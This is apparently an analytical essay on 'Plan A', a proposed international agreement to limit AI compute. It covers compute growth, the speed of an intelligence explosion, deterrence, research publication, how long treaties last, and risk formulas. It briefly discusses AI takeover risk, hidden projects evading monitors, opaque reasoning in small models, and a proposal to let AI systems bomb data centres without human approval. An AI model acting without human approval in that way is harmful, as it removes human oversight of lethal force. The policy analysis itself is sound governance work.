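Tom Davidson makes the second point in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wooden buildings. Under Plan A, total compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040. In the first three years, a hidden stock's share of the world's compute would shrink from 0.25 percent to 0.0025 percent, but anyone who broke the deal openly would have a hundred times as much compute to use.

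The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If so, the speed-up after any period of growth is:

*speed-up = s^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)*

Here s is the speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute. With s = 5, a hundredfold increase gives 5², or 25, and a ten-thousandfold increase gives 5⁴, or about 600. Larsen instead estimates that cutting compute tenfold makes the explosion 6 times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The table applies these values to an explosion that would take a year with the compute of 2030.

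| Speed-up per tenfold increase | Duration if the deal fails in 2033 | Duration if it fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The last column applies an estimate for one tenfold step to four such steps. Some experiments also take a minimum time no matter how many chips are available, so the real figures for 2040 are probably longer. Even with the 2033 figures, governments would have very little time to react.

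The number of potential defectors would grow too. By the mid-2030s, many companies in many countries would have enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to start one because it feared that another would.

Plan A tries to deter violations by threatening to destroy the violator's data centres. Davidson acknowledges that the threat is meant to solve the problem, but he doubts that leaders would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works because countries don't attack when they know the other side would strike back. For the same reason, China would leave American data centres alone after an American violation, since the United States would destroy Chinese ones in return. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. That would mean ruining most of both economies, and Nvidia has already successfully lobbied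 Washington to loosen controls on its chips. Davidson proposes letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval, which many people would find more frightening than the problem it is meant to solve.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. If an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can hardly make things worse. If a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast explosion and the risk was only 10 percent, building up compute could raise the risk greatly.

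Davidson would start by limiting chips and improving software slowly, partly because governments can build more compute later if they need it, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres worth trillions of dollars. He concedes that this choice has a drawback. With plenty of compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, while smaller and cleverer models may reason in internal numbers that nobody can follow. He is unsure which approach is safer and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

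His argument about changing course seems right to me only for the early years, when nobody knows whether monitors can find hidden projects or whether the threat to destroy data centres is credible.

 

### Whether to publish AI research

Plan A would have companies publish their training methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favours this because people could learn which developments are frightening and stop them. Publishing also reduces the reward for inventing a better algorithm, since rivals can copy it immediately. The team sees this as an advantage because it wants progress to come mainly from added chips.

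Critics doubt that the incentive is so simple. A company that publishes still has a head start, and openness may help it recruit researchers, who like to publish. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, has accepted that slowing algorithmic progress will depend mostly on regulators, according to a participant in the launch-post discussion. Companies would also publish new methods before the governments decided whether anyone could use them, so powerful techniques that regulators had forbidden would accumulate over the years. A defector or a hidden project could apply them all immediately.

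Supporters of restricting research want security clearances for people who work on advanced methods and criminal penalties for spreading those methods. They point out that Google published the transformer and its competitors then built their businesses on it, and that the United States has kept military radar and nuclear weapons research secret for decades. The Plan A team replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, and that limits on speech are usually harmful in themselves.

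The dispute depends largely on how likely somebody is to discover a method that needs very little compute. If such a discovery is likely, publishing it would be a disaster. One reply, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, is that such jumps have been rare and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more. Publication can begin later, but nobody can withdraw a method once it is public, which favours holding back new training methods at first while publishing safety results. Officials would then have to decide which research belongs in each category.

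### How long agreements last

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years. The two governments extended it once, for the five years it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) notes that this left the world without enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. According to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), all that remained was a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

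The Iran nuclear deal was much shorter-lived. Iran and six other countries agreed to it in July 2015, and the United States left in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began exceeding those limits the following year. *Disruption and Regression* (Krepon, 2019) lists the deal among several agreements that President Trump abandoned in his first term, including a treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Paris climate agreement. Good inspections did not keep the United States in the Iran deal, because a new president did not want it.

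The NPT has lasted since 1970, so an agreement can survive many changes of leader. But most of its members promised not to build something they did not have, while an AI agreement would ask the two leading countries to hold back an industry they already have. An agreement built around two AI powers could also become inadequate as a third catches up. Kroenig and Marine argue that nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow no longer suffice now that China is projected to have 1,500 warheads by 2035.

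In a supplement called *Deal Decline*, the AI Futures Project estimates how its own deal, Plan A, might fail. Friedman reports that the team sees a roughly 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly chance were constant, that would mean about 6 percent a year and 86 percent over 30 years. A halt might be more or less stable than Plan A, but a 30-year halt would have to survive at least seven American presidential elections.

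Even a deal that collapses after six years may have allowed enough time for important safety research. If a halt collapsed, a covert project that had kept working could start the new race ahead of everyone else. It would start far behind if Plan A collapsed, but its legal rivals could then move extremely fast.

### Compared with no agreement

The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare Plan A with other real plans, not with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices. Residual risk should be judged the same way. A 5 percent chance of disaster from hidden projects, however unacceptable it sounds, should be compared with the chance of disaster if every project were legal.

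A rough comparison needs four numbers:

*risk with an agreement = r + (1 − r) × [c × K + (1 − c) × L]*

Here r is the residual risk from illicit projects, and c is the chance that the agreement collapses. K is the chance that the race after a collapse ends in catastrophe, and L is the chance of catastrophe if the agreement lasts until developers can proceed carefully. The table uses illustrative values of 3 percent for r and 2 percent for L, and the team's 48 percent for c. Using 48 percent treats every serious impairment as a full collapse, which makes the agreement look worse than it should.

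| Risk with no agreement | With an agreement, if the later race is equally dangerous | With an agreement, if the later race is twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 13% |
| 30% | 18% | 32% |
| 90% | 46% | 51% (K cannot exceed 100%) |

In the middle row, with an equally dangerous later race, the residual risk could rise from 3 to 17 percent before the agreement stopped being worthwhile. So an agreement with mediocre detection can still be much better than no agreement. But if a failed agreement makes the later race twice as dangerous, as in the last column, the agreement is worthwhile only to people who already thought the original race was very dangerous.

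The formula doesn't count an agreement's financial costs or the benefits it would delay. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. These costs are small compared with the delayed benefits, such as new medicines and faster economic growth. Participants in the launch-post discussion also expected share prices to crash when governments announced any of these plans.

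### How an agreement could make things worse

An agreement might stop careful developers but leave reckless ones working. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that rules agreed with China would restrict the United States more than China, because China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent their enforcement. An American company that broke the rules would face courts, journalists and its own staff, but a Chinese company with its government's support might face none of them.

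Suppose a careful developer's superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless developer's has a 60 percent chance. If the careful developer has an 80 percent chance of winning an open race, the risk with no agreement is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60, or 28 percent. An agreement that stopped only the careful developer would raise the risk to 60 percent if the reckless one was certain to finish. It would lower the risk only if the reckless developer's chance of finishing fell below about 47 percent.

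This argument is strong against one country stopping alone, because a rival a few months behind would very probably finish. It is weaker against an agreement that also takes away most of the rival's chips. It also assumes that those now leading the race are careful. The AI Futures Project does not expect whoever is ahead to slow down voluntarily, and if every developer is reckless, stopping some of them does no harm.

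Governments could also abuse the powers they need to enforce the rules. A system that records what data centres are doing could also record what citizens ask their AI models, and officials could use lie detectors on dissidents as well as on engineers. In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project said that Plan A would still work if companies left a much larger share of their customers' use unrecorded, and if the plan dropped its ban on publishing model weights. The member added that the rival plans have the same problem, and that only Plan S could plausibly need less surveillance. Even that is doubtful for the MIRI draft, because its limits on research would require monitors to watch what scientists work on.

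Unrestricted development could concentrate power too. The AI Futures Project fears that a race would end with a handful of people controlling the world's only army of superintelligences. Davidson worries that Plan A itself would let China nearly catch up in compute and algorithms, which would give it a better chance of winning if the deal collapsed. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still judges that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

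If an open race would probably end in catastrophe, almost any agreement that removes most of the reckless developers' chips is worth having, even one that may collapse. If the chance of catastrophe is near 10 percent, the case for an agreement is much weaker, and one is worth having only if it does not build up compute for a later race.

Governments could also start with smaller steps. Friedman suggests that they notify each other of large projects, test models for particular catastrophic abilities and set up crisis hotlines, then take on stricter obligations if these measures succeed. The Center for American Progress urged the United States and China to use their September dialogue to discuss moderating the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. Such steps would do almost nothing to stop a hidden project, but little would be lost if they failed, and each government could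 see whether the other kept minor commitments before relying on it to keep major ones.
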